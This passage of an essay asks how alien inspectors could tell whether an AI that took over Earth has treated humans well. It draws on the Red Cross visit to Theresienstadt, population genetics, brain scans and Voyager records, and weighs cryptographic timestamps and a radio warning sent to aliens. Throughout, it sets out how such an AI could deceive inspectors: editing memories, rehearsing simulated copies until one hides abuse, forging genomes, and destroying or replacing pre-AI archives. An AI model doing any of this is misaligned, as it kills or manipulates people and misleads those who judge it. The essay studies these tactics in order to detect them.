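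Private interviews can protect witnesses from threats. The ICRC normally treated them as non-negotiable in prisoner-of-war camps, but Rossel went without them. An inspector would want to hold the interviews on its own ship, where the AI couldn't listen, and to bring each witness's family along so that the AI couldn't hold them hostage. Private interviews don't help if the AI has changed what the witness believes, because the witness will praise it sincerely. Crude alterations might show up as different witnesses using identical phrases, or as an inability to discuss certain subjects. The inspector could also watch how people react to bad news, since someone altered only to seem happy may not know how to grieve. If the AI relied on drugs or signals to implants, the effect might wear off after a few months on the ship.

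Bodies can preserve evidence of events that people have forgotten. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and never renews, so severe hunger at the age of three can leave a line that is still there at sixty. If people with such lines remember happy childhoods, that is a reason to suspect that their memories have been altered. An AI could hide physical evidence by replacing teeth and removing scars and implants. But a kind AI would also repair people's teeth, and might even erase terrible memories if they asked, so signs of repair could be evidence of either good care or a cover-up. To recognise altered brains, an alien inspector would also need to know what unaltered ones look like, and the AI may control every example.

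Genes and population structure can reveal that people are missing. Suppose the AI killed everyone except 10,000 people chosen at random. A genetic variant carried by one person in a million would have about a 1% chance of surviving in that group. Eight billion people carry enormous numbers of such rare variants, so if later generations lacked them, that would suggest the population had once been very small. A sudden lack of old or disabled people might be a sign of selective killing, though a kind AI might have cured them. To hide the killing, the AI could write rare variants from stored genomes back into embryos, but if it did so carelessly, the variants would appear beside the wrong stretches of DNA.

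The inspector could also compare the number of living people with the number their ruined cities once housed. If there was once housing for eight billion people and only ten million remain, the AI might explain that people chose to have fewer children. With one child per couple, each generation is half the size of the one before, so the fall would take nearly ten generations, or about 300 years. If the AI took over only a century ago, that choice can't account for the whole fall. An AI that rewrote people's memories could make them all repeat its explanation, but the population would still have fallen too fast to fit it. To hide this, the AI would also have to pull down the empty cities or make the takeover seem longer ago.

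Comparing people's memories is a good way to catch an AI that has edited only some of them. To hide the murder of one woman, the AI must alter the memories of everyone who knew her. If each of a million victims had 500 acquaintances, it could have to make as many as 500 million edits. Even then, a widower might still lay two plates for dinner out of habit, without knowing why. Witnesses who agree too closely would also be suspicious.

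An AI with enough time could avoid this work by waiting. Unless people live much longer than they do now, nobody who remembers the takeover will be alive 120 years later. A visitor who arrives after that could interview every human on Earth in private and hear only what the AI had taught them about their ancestors.

### Contentment that the keeper produced

An inspector who established that people were sincerely content would still have to find out why. The survivor who praised the summer of 1944 was presumably sincere, but was comparing it with the rest of their time in Theresienstadt, under conditions set by the SS. People born under an AI might have only the conditions it set to compare their treatment with.

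Philosophers call desires that adjust to what is available "adaptive preferences." Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time may learn to want little, so anyone who asks only whether they are satisfied will underestimate how badly off they are.

Their contentment may still count for something. If a good life is simply one that feels good to the person living it, then people whom the AI has made happy have good lives, however it did so. Parents also shape their children's preferences, and they don't wrong a child by teaching them to love reading. But Turchin's minimal standard of benevolence rules out rewriting people's minds against their will, even if everyone thanks the AI afterwards.

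An inspector could test whether people remain content when they know the alternatives and are free to leave. The inspector could tell them how humans lived before the takeover, offer them passage elsewhere, and see who goes. People who are only frightened or resigned might leave. People with good lives would mostly stay, but so would people whom the AI had altered to love their captivity. The test can therefore distinguish good treatment from ordinary captivity, but not from captivity in which the AI has removed the desire to leave.

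It may be more revealing to ask whom the preferences benefit. If an AI shaped people for its own convenience, they will probably want things that are easy to provide. They might have no wish to travel and no curiosity about the takeover. People raised for their own good would probably include some who want things that are hard to provide and some who can't stand the AI. The AI could stage this variety, just as the SS staged the trial of a thief to make Theresienstadt look like an ordinary town. But if somebody demands a large island and the AI hands it over, the AI has still given up the island, even if it staged the demand.

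### Surviving as an exhibit

If observers reward an AI for showing them living humans, it has a reason to keep some humans alive, but no reason to improve their lives in ways the observers can't check. An indifferent AI would look for the population that was smallest and needed the fewest resources while still passing inspection. On the grabby aliens model, it might have to maintain that population for hundreds of millions of years before any observers arrived.

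The *Progenitors* post accepts that people might live at bare subsistence and without political power while the AI spread through space, and that on some moral views a long, joyless future would be worse than a quick end. A commenter on Miller's letter worried that appeals of this kind might lower the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of vast suffering. More demanding inspections would help, because the AI would have to treat people better to pass them, but only for as long as it expected more inspections.

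The SS kept people alive in this way at Auschwitz. From September 1943, a section known as the family camp held Jews from Theresienstadt, eventually including the 7,503 deported before the visit. The SS allowed a school there, which impressed visiting SS officers. No surviving document explains the camp's purpose, but the SS probably wanted the prisoners to write reassuring letters to their relatives. It may also have planned to show the prisoners to the Red Cross. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, approved the visit to Theresienstadt, he also approved one to a labour camp, which according to holocaust.cz was probably the family camp.

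Conditions were so bad that about 1,140 of the first 5,000 prisoners died within six months. In early March 1944 the SS made the survivors of that group write postcards dated 25 March. On the night of 8 March it murdered nearly 3,800 of them.

After Rossel reported that nobody left Theresienstadt, the ICRC did not press for a visit to the second camp. The historians Miroslav Kárný and Otto Dov Kulka argue that the SS then had no further use for the people it was keeping there. In July the SS picked out about 3,500 of them, mostly for forced labour, and murdered the other 6,500.

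## Copied, re-created and simulated humans as exhibits

Once the SS had murdered the prisoners of the family camp, it could not have shown them to a later visitor. But an AI might be able to kill everyone, keep enough information to make convincing humans again, and create them only when an observer was on the way. It would then not have to look after a population for hundreds of millions of years in case somebody came.

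### Scans, clones, simulations and puppets

An AI could show an observer stored brain scans, bodies grown from stored genomes, running simulations of people, or puppets that look and talk like people but feel nothing.

A brain scan here means a file that describes a brain in enough detail to reproduce the person's memories and character. If each scan took up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), scans of eight billion people would take up eight yottabytes, far too much for today's data centres but probably not for an AI that can take asteroids apart. An observer who can read a genuine scan can search a lifetime of memories for evidence about the time before the AI made it. The scan can't show what happened afterwards, such as whether the person died on the scanning table or lived happily to a hundred. It also comes without a body, so the observer has no teeth or bones to compare with the memories,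 and an AI can edit a file without leaving a trace.

Genomes would take up several hundred thousand times less space than the scans. One is about 1.5 gigabytes uncompressed, so eight billion would fit into 12 exabytes. People the AI grew from these genomes would have real bones and feelings. Their existence would prove that the AI once had human DNA, but they would remember nothing from before their own childhoods, and their bodies would not show how the original owners of their genomes had died.

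A simulation of a person is a running computer model that thinks and answers as the person would. An observer could talk to it for years, but the AI can rehearse the interview first, which a jailer can't do in the same way with living prisoners. It can make many copies of the same person, vary the greeting or the lighting slightly, interview each copy, and present the interview that went best. Suppose the AI has mistreated the people it simulates, and only 1% of the copies would keep quiet about it. Out of 1,000 copies, about ten will keep quiet, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000, so the AI doesn't need to threaten anyone or edit memories. An observer could reduce the problem by running the simulation on its own computers, where the AI can't pause it and try again, although the AI would still have chosen which copy to hand over.

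Puppets are bodies or on-screen characters that the AI operates itself. They prove that it knows how humans look and talk, which it could have learned from old films.

An AI that killed everybody on the first day could produce any of the four.

### Selling backups to aliens

Some people who study AI risk think an AI might keep copies of humans for trade rather than to deceive anyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a wholly indifferent AI would destroy people for their energy and atoms, and to stop them building a rival. In the discussion below the post, he agreed that the AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave rough odds of mass killing in the same discussion, but did not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's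 brain and revived the people later. Soares, by contrast, wrote that every continuation of humanity he found plausible passed through something he would call death, and he did not count an "optimized" imitation of humanity as survival.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He thought AIs might spare people because they cared slightly about them, or because others, such as aliens the AIs met later, would give them something in return. He gave trade somewhat more weight than kindness.

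Soares replied that Greenblatt seemed to find the sale of backups more likely than not, whereas to him it looked like one narrow outcome among many. He also expected most versions to include a step most people would call death. He was unsure what survival would mean if the AI sold several copies of you, if your copy first ran in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the aliens altered your mind before restoring you. He was happy to admit the possibility, but thought it too exotic to mention in every warning that AI could kill everyone.

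Greenblatt answered similar doubts from other readers by arguing that an AI willing to save brain scans should be willing to keep people physically alive, because on a cosmic scale this takes few extra resources. Sparing people would lose the AI resources mainly through delay, since distant galaxies move permanently out of reach while it holds back its industry. In either case it would have to round people up, then scan them or build them shelters before it ruins the environment. Greenblatt thinks the two delays are comparable, and that either would lose the AI well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Once it has spread across many galaxies, giving humans a star of their own would take an even smaller share.

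The owner of a fortune may not want to give away even a small share of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the sunlight Earth needs to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault won't send you that money merely because he can afford to.

A different objection, from one of Greenblatt's readers, matters more for the argument from later observers. The reader argued that stored uploads should attract more buyers than living people do. Some aliens might care about human welfare, but others might only be curious, and might prefer a pristine copy to a population that had changed over millions of years. By storing people, the AI would lose only the buyers who insist on the original solar system continuing without a break and won't accept a reconstruction, which the reader thought a weirdly specific thing to care about. Greenblatt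 found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people regard as nearly as bad as death.

The reader is probably right about collectors, who can be satisfied with a good copy and need to check only that it is authentic. A judge deciding whether the AI is safe to deal with has to be as fussy as the buyers the reader dismissed, because an identical scan could come from an AI that killed the person it had scanned the next morning. Demand from collectors could even outweigh the judges' scrutiny. If most aliens would pay for backups and few would ask what happened to the originals, an AI could scan everybody, kill them and still profit.

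### Telling survivors from replacements

In a 2023 letter, Miller claims that aliens who have picked up Earth's signals, or who are watching now, may be able to tell whether the humans they meet are recent creations or the remnants of an exterminated civilization. That could affect how far the aliens trust the AI. Miller also asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to first make sure it can bring them back. *Epistle to the Successor* warns the AI that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust it. That would require them to know they had been resurrected.

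Re-created humans might not know that they were re-created. In the comments on *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, a post arguing that AIs will probably keep humanity alive but powerless, its author describes how a superintelligence unwilling to do even that much could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data. AIs pretending to be human would make up the first society, with its culture restored from internet archives. The children who grew up there would have real children of their own, and the AIs could fake their own deaths from old age. A century later, every witness would honestly describe an ordinary family history.

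Earth's earlier signals would not expose this unless the AI had been careless. An alien with recordings of old broadcasts could compare the people it meets with those from before the takeover, but the AI has a much fuller archive of the same broadcasts and could use it to make them match. The signals also stop being independent evidence at the takeover, before the extermination. They might reveal a silence between the extermination and the restart, but the AI could fill that with invented broadcasts.

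Miller's other suggestion, that a probe near Earth could have watched the cities empty out, is much better. A commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* adds that old civilizations with hidden probes could tell younger ones without probes what they saw. An observer with neither a probe nor an older civilization to inform it must examine the people and the planet.

The simplest check is people's ages. If the AI began growing people forty years ago, nobody will be older than forty, though it could avoid this by starting a century before it expected visitors. Ruins are harder to fake. If Earth stood empty for two centuries, trees will have grown through the floors, and a visitor will find no graves, rubbish or repairs from those years, unless the AI has cleared the site or planted false evidence. A visitor might also look for head lice, which live only on humans and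 starve within a day or two without them. Lice whose DNA suggested an unbroken line of descent would be modest evidence that humans never died out, since the AI would otherwise have had to think of preserving lice. Their absence would mean little, because a kind AI would surely have got rid of them.

Geneticists call an episode in which a population becomes very small a bottleneck, and missing rare variants are one sign of it. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* gives the standard formulas for an idealised population of N individuals. Heterozygosity, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, falls by a fraction 1 ÷ 2N in each generation. For a variant with frequency p:

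chance of losing the variant in one generation = (1 − p)²ᴺ

The table applies these formulas to an AI that restarts humanity from a limited number of stored genomes.

| Genomes used | Heterozygosity lost | Chance of losing a variant with a frequency of 1% | Chance of losing a variant with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.3% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | practically none | 82% |
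| 100,000 | 0.0005% | practically none | practically none |

*Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* found a similar contrast by simulating a guanaco herd founded by 15 animals. The number of variants fell by about 29%, while heterozygosity fell by only 3.5%.

The visitor can't notice that variants are missing without knowing what was there before. Three female white-tailed deer and one male founded a population in Finland in 1934. Kekkonen, Wikström and Brommer (2012), in *Heterozygosity in an Isolated Population of a Large Mammal*, compared their descendants with deer from Oklahoma and found 41% fewer variants per genetic marker, but only 7% lower heterozygosity. Without that comparison, the Finnish deer might have looked much less unusual. If an AI had killed all other humans, the visitor would have no outside population to compare the exhibited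 humans with.

Measuring the length of shared DNA partly gets round this. Two people with a recent common ancestor share long identical stretches of DNA, which get shorter with each generation. If many people share stretches of a given length, their ancestors must have been few at the corresponding time. Using this method, *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* found a collapse around the time of European contact in the DNA of only 33 Indigenous people from southern Mexico. Their estimated effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate, fell from about 94,100 some 42 generations ago to about 4,800 eight generations ago, with wide margins of error. *Ancestry-specific recent effective population size in the Americas* found a low point about 12 generations ago in several populations, even though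 their numbers had recovered quickly.

The visitor's method matters. *Reconstructing Native American Migrations from Whole-Genome and Whole-Exome Data* looked at how common each variant was and could not detect the same catastrophe. Old remains help a great deal. Lindo, Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues (2016), in *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population*, compared the protein-coding DNA of people who lived before and after contact. The review *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* reports that a comparison of this kind, using 50 ancient and living individuals, dated a collapse to about 175 years ago, when smallpox and other epidemics were spreading.

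A population bottleneck also doesn't show who was responsible for it. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates when populations shrank and how severely, but the causes it lists, including disease, enslavement, warfare and displacement, come from historical accounts. An AI responsible for a bottleneck could therefore blame it on a plague.

All these tests catch an AI that saved too few genomes. An AI that used 12 exabytes to store everyone's genome could restart humanity without a bottleneck. If it wanted only ten million people, it could pick that many genomes at random, and the result would look much like a population that had shrunk to that size by having fewer children. It could also invent genomes. *Reconstructed Lost Native American Populations from Eastern Brazil* describes how geneticists pieced together genomes of vanished groups from fragments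 in living descendants. Population sizes estimated from the assembled genomes overlapped with those of real Native American groups, so a visitor could not rely on such estimates to expose a competent forger.

A long gap between killing people and re-creating them might still be detectable, because stored genomes do not mutate. Each child has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent had. If people have lived without interruption for the 600 years since the takeover, as the AI claims, that is about 20 generations, and a person alive today should carry about 1,400 mutations that arose in that time. If the AI had instead stored the genomes and restarted the population 60 years ago, the figure would be about 140. To count these mutations, the visitor would need DNA from before the takeover, perhaps from a grave that the AI had missed. The AI could defeat the test by adding mutations to the embryos,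 or by restarting the population soon after killing the previous one.

An observer who arrives late therefore has a fair chance of catching an AI that kept poor backups or waited too long to repopulate. The survivors' genes would be little help against an AI that saved every genome and repopulated the cities within a few years, so the observer would need evidence from outside the AI's control.

### Whether a faithful fake is a kindness

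A forger who aims high enough runs into an odd difficulty. Faking a detailed history from nothing can take about as much computation as simulating it, and if simulated people have feelings, an AI that simulates a happy village has created one. Suppose the manager of the care home hires actors to play contented residents, and must then house them, feed them and keep them contented for ten years. The manager is still lying about what happened to the old residents, but by now is running quite a good home. For an AI, the argument needs three premises:

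1. The observer is so hard to fool that the AI has to simulate people in full, including what they think and feel.
2. A simulation that complete has experiences of its own.
3. The simulated people's lives go well, and not only while somebody is watching.

If all three hold, an observer who concludes that people are living well under this AI is mistaken only about who those people are.

Philosophers disagree about the second premise. Functionalists think a mind depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so a faithful simulation of a happy person would be happy. John Searle objected to such views that simulating a mind need not produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

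The first premise looks weaker, because puppets may be enough. One of Greenblatt's readers suggests that an AI that wants humans around might be satisfied with an easily made fake, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet, and thinks many human desires work this way. A determined inspector won't accept a toy, but the AI only has to produce what the inspector sees and hears. A novelist can write dialogue for a whole town without anybody in the town feeling anything, and one AI could speak for 10,000 villagers in the same way. Longer and less predictable conversations would force it to model each villager more closely. Even so, no known behavioural test can distinguish a person who feels from a perfect actor. An observer with access to the computers might do better by checking whether they contain 10,000 separate brain models or a single mind playing all the parts.

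Even genuine simulations may not run for long. If an observer interviews 10,000 people for an hour each and the AI runs them only for that hour, the display contains about 1.1 years of human experience. Eight billion people living for a century would have 800 billion years. Robin Hanson considers a similar problem in *Non-Grabby Legacies*, where people leave stored minds containing information that aliens might want, in return for being run again. If many people tried this, they would undercut each other, and someone who asked for a week of life would lose out to someone who asked for a day. Greenblatt is more hopeful about uploads in general, because running a few takes so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. But if the AI's only motive is to pass an inspection, it has no reason to keep running them afterwards.

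The second premise also counts against the forger. If simulated people have experiences, so did the 990 copies in the rehearsal who spoke about their mistreatment, and whom the AI presumably deleted. An AI that used puppets would at least have avoided this harm. The more convincing the performance has to be, the more failed copies there are likely to be.

None of this helps the people whom the AI killed, unless the simulations are those same people. Readers of *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* disagree about a similar question, whether reviving a frozen brain would bring back its owner. One of them regards a copy with the same memories as something like a twin, and doesn't much care whether it exists. The post's author thinks the answer depends on whether enough information survives to work out the person's mind. Greenblatt counts an upload without consent as death unless the person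 would accept it on reflection. He also counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains to make them approve of it. By that standard, an AI that edited its uploads to praise it would have killed the people it exhibits.

An observer who wants to predict how the AI will treat a new partner should be unimpressed even if every premise is true, because the AI killed the people it had power over, replaced them when this became useful, and lied about it. The replacements' happiness is good for them, but it gives the observer little reason to expect better treatment than the originals got.

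## Records of humanity made before advanced AI

An observer who suspects that the AI has replaced its creators or rewritten their history needs records older than the AI to compare with its account. People have left many records of themselves and designed a few to outlast civilization.

### What a baseline can show

Suppose a relative photographed all forty-three residents of the care home on the day the manager arrived. If the manager now presents three residents and claims that the home never had more, the photograph disproves this. But it can't be used to check a claim that the other forty died peacefully in their sleep.

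Records from before the takeover give an observer a baseline. Census tables show that there were about eight billion people. A geneticist could compare living humans with the DNA in old databases. Diaries, wills and opinion polls show what people wanted. If the humans the observer meets want none of those things, something has changed their wishes, though the cause may be several centuries of ordinary history.

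A baseline alone is no evidence of how the AI behaved, because a kind AI and a cruel one would inherit the same census, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It helps only by ruling out false accounts. Suppose a cruel AI's false account would be believed 90% of the time without a baseline, and a baseline would expose half of the accounts that would otherwise be believed. The cruel AI would then succeed 45% of the time. If a kind AI leaves a convincing record 95% of the time, the baseline raises the likelihood ratio of a convincing record, kind to cruel, from 1.06 to 2.1.

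Records made before advanced AI are less useful as a check if the AI knows what they contain, because it can fit its story to them. The Soviet commission at Katyn did this when it fitted testimony to the German list of the dead. Records that the AI has never read would be more useful, but AI companies train their models on a large share of everything people have published.

### The Voyager records

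The two Voyager probes that NASA launched in 1977 each carry a gold-plated copper record. How It Works' *Voyager's Golden Record* lists 115 images, greetings in 55 languages and dialects, music and sounds of nature. The record also includes a printed message in which President Carter put the world's population at more than four billion. The committee that chose the contents left out war, poverty and disease, so an alien who had only the record might conclude that humans lived in a paradise before the AI took over.

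According to NASA, the cover has a small patch of very pure uranium-238 that serves as a clock. Half of the uranium will decay in 4.51 billion years, and about 300 million of its roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ atoms decay each year. A finder could work out when the probe left by comparing the remaining uranium with the elements it has decayed into. A map of pulsars, stars that flash at known and slowly changing rates, gives a second way to find the date.

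Wear poses little threat to the Voyager records. According to a 2020 paper quoted by IFLScience, the side of each record facing the spacecraft will probably survive for about five billion years. Over the same period, the outward-facing side has a 99% chance of becoming unreadable on Voyager 1 and a 20% chance on Voyager 2.

The AI is a more serious threat. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1 became the first human-made object to travel one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres, from Earth. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives its speed as about 61,000 kilometres an hour. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reported that at the end of November the spacecraft was sending a carrier signal with no data in it, but the record it carries doesn't depend on a working transmitter.

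The AI would have no trouble finding the probe. Bailer-Jones (2019), in *Future stellar flybys of the Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft*, projected the paths of four probes millions of years ahead, and treated the uncertainty in their courses as negligible compared with the uncertainty in the motions of the stars. How soon a faster craft would reach Voyager 1 depends on the difference in speed:

time to catch up = Voyager's distance when the craft leaves ÷ (speed of the craft − speed of Voyager)

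*Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) describes 1% of light speed as realistic for a thin sail pushed by starlight. That is 2,998 kilometres a second, or 2,981 kilometres a second faster than Voyager. At that difference in speed, the sail would close a gap of 25.9 billion kilometres to Voyager in 8.7 million seconds, or 101 days. The table omits the time the craft needs to accelerate.

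| Speed of the chasing craft | If it leaves now | If it leaves in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Voyager's speed | 48 years | 148 years |
| 0.1% of light speed | 2.9 years | 8.9 years |
| 1% of light speed | 101 days | 308 days |
| 10% of light speed | 10 days | 31 days |

Even if the AI waited 1,000 years to launch a craft, at 1% of light speed it would reach Voyager in about six years. The craft could destroy the record by hitting it, since at that speed each kilogram carries as much energy as about 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Replacing the record would be harder, because the craft would have to slow down to Voyager's speed and the AI would have to put the right mixture of uranium and decay products on the new cover. An AI with decades to spare could probably do it.

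A superintelligence may leave the Voyager probes alone. Nothing on them dates from after 1977, so an AI that intends to tell the truth about the twentieth century loses nothing by not tampering with them.

NASA's signals to the probes are safer from tampering than the probes themselves, because no craft will ever overtake them. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023) notes that these transmissions continue past the spacecraft towards the stars behind them, and are about 1,000 times stronger than typical radio leakage from Earth. The oldest are now nearly 50 light-years away. Their value as a record of humanity is limited, since they consist mostly of instructions to a spacecraft.

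### Archives on the Moon and on Earth

The Moon is much easier to reach, and the Artemis II astronauts got there in about three days. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 11 left a small silicon disc there with messages from the leaders of 73 countries. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, later put about 30 million pages, including most of the English Wikipedia, on a stack of thin nickel discs aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet. The lander crashed in April 2019, but the foundation thinks the discs survived. Another of the foundation's libraries landed on the Moon in February 2024.

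The Moon is a good place to store nickel discs because it has no air or rain to corrode them. But the AI would know where each lander came down and could collect the discs within a week. It could also etch new ones. A later inspector might notice disturbed dust at the site, unless the AI had smoothed it over.

On Earth, the best-protected archives are underground. The Arctic World Archive keeps reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago. In 2020, the company GitHub deposited 21 terabytes of computer code there, on film meant to last 1,000 years. Germany has stored microfilm in a mine tunnel near Freiburg since 1975 and now has more than a billion images there. The Memory of Mankind project stores texts and pictures on ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt, Austria.

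One advantage of film and ceramics over hard disks is that nobody can edit them over the internet. The AI would have to make a false reel or tablet, give it the right signs of age, and send a machine into the mine to plant it. Ceramics slowly absorb natural radiation after firing, so a laboratory can estimate when a tablet was fired, but a forger can irradiate a new one to make it seem older.

A box buried in secret is safer than a famous vault, but how much safer depends on how hard the AI is willing to look. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, which a billion machines could search in just over 100 days if each checked one square metre a minute. That search would be impractical for any government, but perhaps not for an AI that was planning to mine the surface anyway.

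Web archives are the most detailed baseline for checking a superintelligence's record, and the least secure. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, passed one trillion saved web pages in October 2025. These pages show what people bought, believed and quarrelled about. But they are stored on hard disks that wear out within years, so after an AI takeover they would survive only if the AI kept copying them, and it could alter them as it did so. Human attackers forced the archive offline for days in October 2024, and a superintelligence could do this more easily.

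The AI could therefore reach all of these archives, but cryptography offers observers some help in detecting changes to digital files.

### How to prove that a file is old

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American company Bellcore, published *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, which proposed a way to prove that a file had existed by a certain date without trusting whoever kept it. Their method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in an encyclopedia changes about half the bits in its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash as the first.

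With the later addition of a printed anchor, the method works like this:

1. An archivist computes the hash of a file and sends only the hash to a timestamping service, so the file itself can stay private.
2. The service combines this hash with the one from its previous certificate and hashes the two together. Every certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones, and nobody can insert a new one without changing everything after it.
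3. From time to time, the service publishes its latest hash somewhere that many people will keep it. This is the anchor. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta helped to found, began printing one every week in the *New York Times* in 1995.
4. Years later, an observer hashes the file, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the old newspaper. If they match, the file existed when the newspaper went to press.

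A later version arranges the hashes in a tree, which lets one anchor cover an enormous archive. The observer needs only about 40 intermediate hashes to connect one page out of a trillion to the anchor.

The timestamp proves only that a file is at least as old as the anchor. People can timestamp lies, and the AI can still delete the file, leaving an observer with only its fingerprint.

The anchor also has to be outside the AI's control. If the AI owned every library and printing press, it could write a false file, compute its hash, and print replacement copies of the newspaper. Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transaction history thousands of computers store, can also serve as an anchor, but all those computers are within the AI's reach. An observer needs a copy of the hash that was sent beyond the AI's reach before the takeover.

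Some timestamping services sign each certificate with a secret key instead of publishing a record in a newspaper. After a takeover, those certificates would be worthless, because the AI could take the key from the service's computer and sign certificates with any date it liked.

### Whether the hash would hold

The other requirement is a hash function that the AI can't break. By late 2026, AI systems had begun to find new attacks on cryptography, but the published attacks do not threaten the standard hash functions.

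News reports often confuse attacks on hash functions with attacks on RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Someone who factored a service's RSA key could forge its signature, but this would not help anyone match a SHA-256 hash that a newspaper had already printed, because SHA-256 has no key to factor. When rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI had broken RSA, Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they were false.

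The discovery behind the excitement, made by Anthropic's Claude model, was an attack involving lattices, the mathematical structures underlying newer standards for key exchange and signatures. A panel of cryptographers examined it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and breaking the current standards with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but it again targets public-key cryptography, which timestamps with a published anchor can do without.

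Earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that found failures in eight published constructions, including a signature scheme whose own obscure hash gave the same output for two different messages.

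OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not help forgers in practice. The hypothesis held that a certain kind of logic problem takes exponential time to solve, and a forger can express the search for a matching file as a problem of that kind. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the visible universe's roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

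Trying every possibility won't work for SHA-256. Even a quantum computer would need around 2¹²⁸ steps to find a file that matches a given hash. An executive at the security company Tenable estimated that this would take about 800 million times the age of the universe at a trillion steps a second, as reported by 南 (2026) in *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*. Adding machines reduces the time only by the square root of their number, so a million billion of them would still need about 25 times the age of the universe.

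A forger would therefore need a mathematical shortcut. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that today's kind of AI won't find a practical one. RSA and lattices have a mathematical structure that an attacker can exploit, whereas the designers of a good hash function try to leave none. BLAKE3, which Aumasson helped to design, is a long sequence of simple operations that interfere with one another. Aumasson adds that researchers have spent thousands of hours on the obvious line of attack and have had little success against full versions.

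The point about structure might hold even against a superintelligence. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence, because they only show that people haven't broken these functions, and nobody has proved that any of them is secure.

The forger must match a hash that somebody else has already published. This helps the observer, because matching a published hash is harder than making two new files with the same hash. Researchers have made such pairs for two older functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to match a published hash for either. An archivist could also publish hashes from several unrelated functions, so that the forger would need one false file that matched them all.

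### A warning to aliens

Radio could put an anchor permanently out of the AI's reach, and the message could contain much more than a hash. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests using existing transmitters, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, to send a short, repeating message. It would tell aliens that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence, and that they should never run a program or build a machine from instructions that come from Earth unless they have verified that no malicious AI is in charge. It would also tell them to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and say that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create.

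The post suggests that the message could influence the AI even if no alien ever hears it. The AI would learn of the broadcast from its training data and could not be sure that nobody was listening. If the senders aimed at the Andromeda galaxy, the AI would have to wait five million years before it could conclude that no reply was coming. A supporter adds that the senders must make the broadcast public so that the AI knows about it.

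Commenters doubted that the signal would be strong enough. One asked whether humans could even send such a message to a civilization with the same technology at Proxima Centauri, and another wanted a calculation for Andromeda. The replies relied on the idea that advanced aliens would have bigger receivers, without working out how big. The figures for an Arecibo-type radar, which could send ten bits a second to a large human-built receiver 150 light-years away, allow an estimate:

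- At Proxima, 4.2 light-years away, the same receiver could pick up about 12,500 bits a second, or a page of text in under two seconds.
- At Andromeda, ten bits a second would require a dish about 3,200 kilometres across, nearly as wide as the Moon.
- If the senders slowed down to one bit every 100 seconds, a dish about 100 kilometres across would be enough, and a 1,000-bit message would take 28 hours.

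The beam would be about 1,000 light-years wide when it reached Andromeda, so it would cover millions of stars. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020, so the senders would need a comparable transmitter. Power is a smaller obstacle than the sceptics feared, as long as the aliens have large dishes pointed in the right direction at the right time.

Decoding is harder. The post mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for any civilization that knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether anyone had tested it on physicists who had never seen it before, and nobody in the discussion knew of such a test. One supporter pointed out that human hackers have broken much more complex codes. The commenter replied that codebreakers at least know the solution will make sense, while an English speaker who had never heard of Chinese characters might find plain Chinese no easier than encrypted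 English. The supporter also suggested sending pictures line by line, as old televisions received them. Pictures could show what humans look like, but it is less clear how they could show that a superintelligence treated its creators well.

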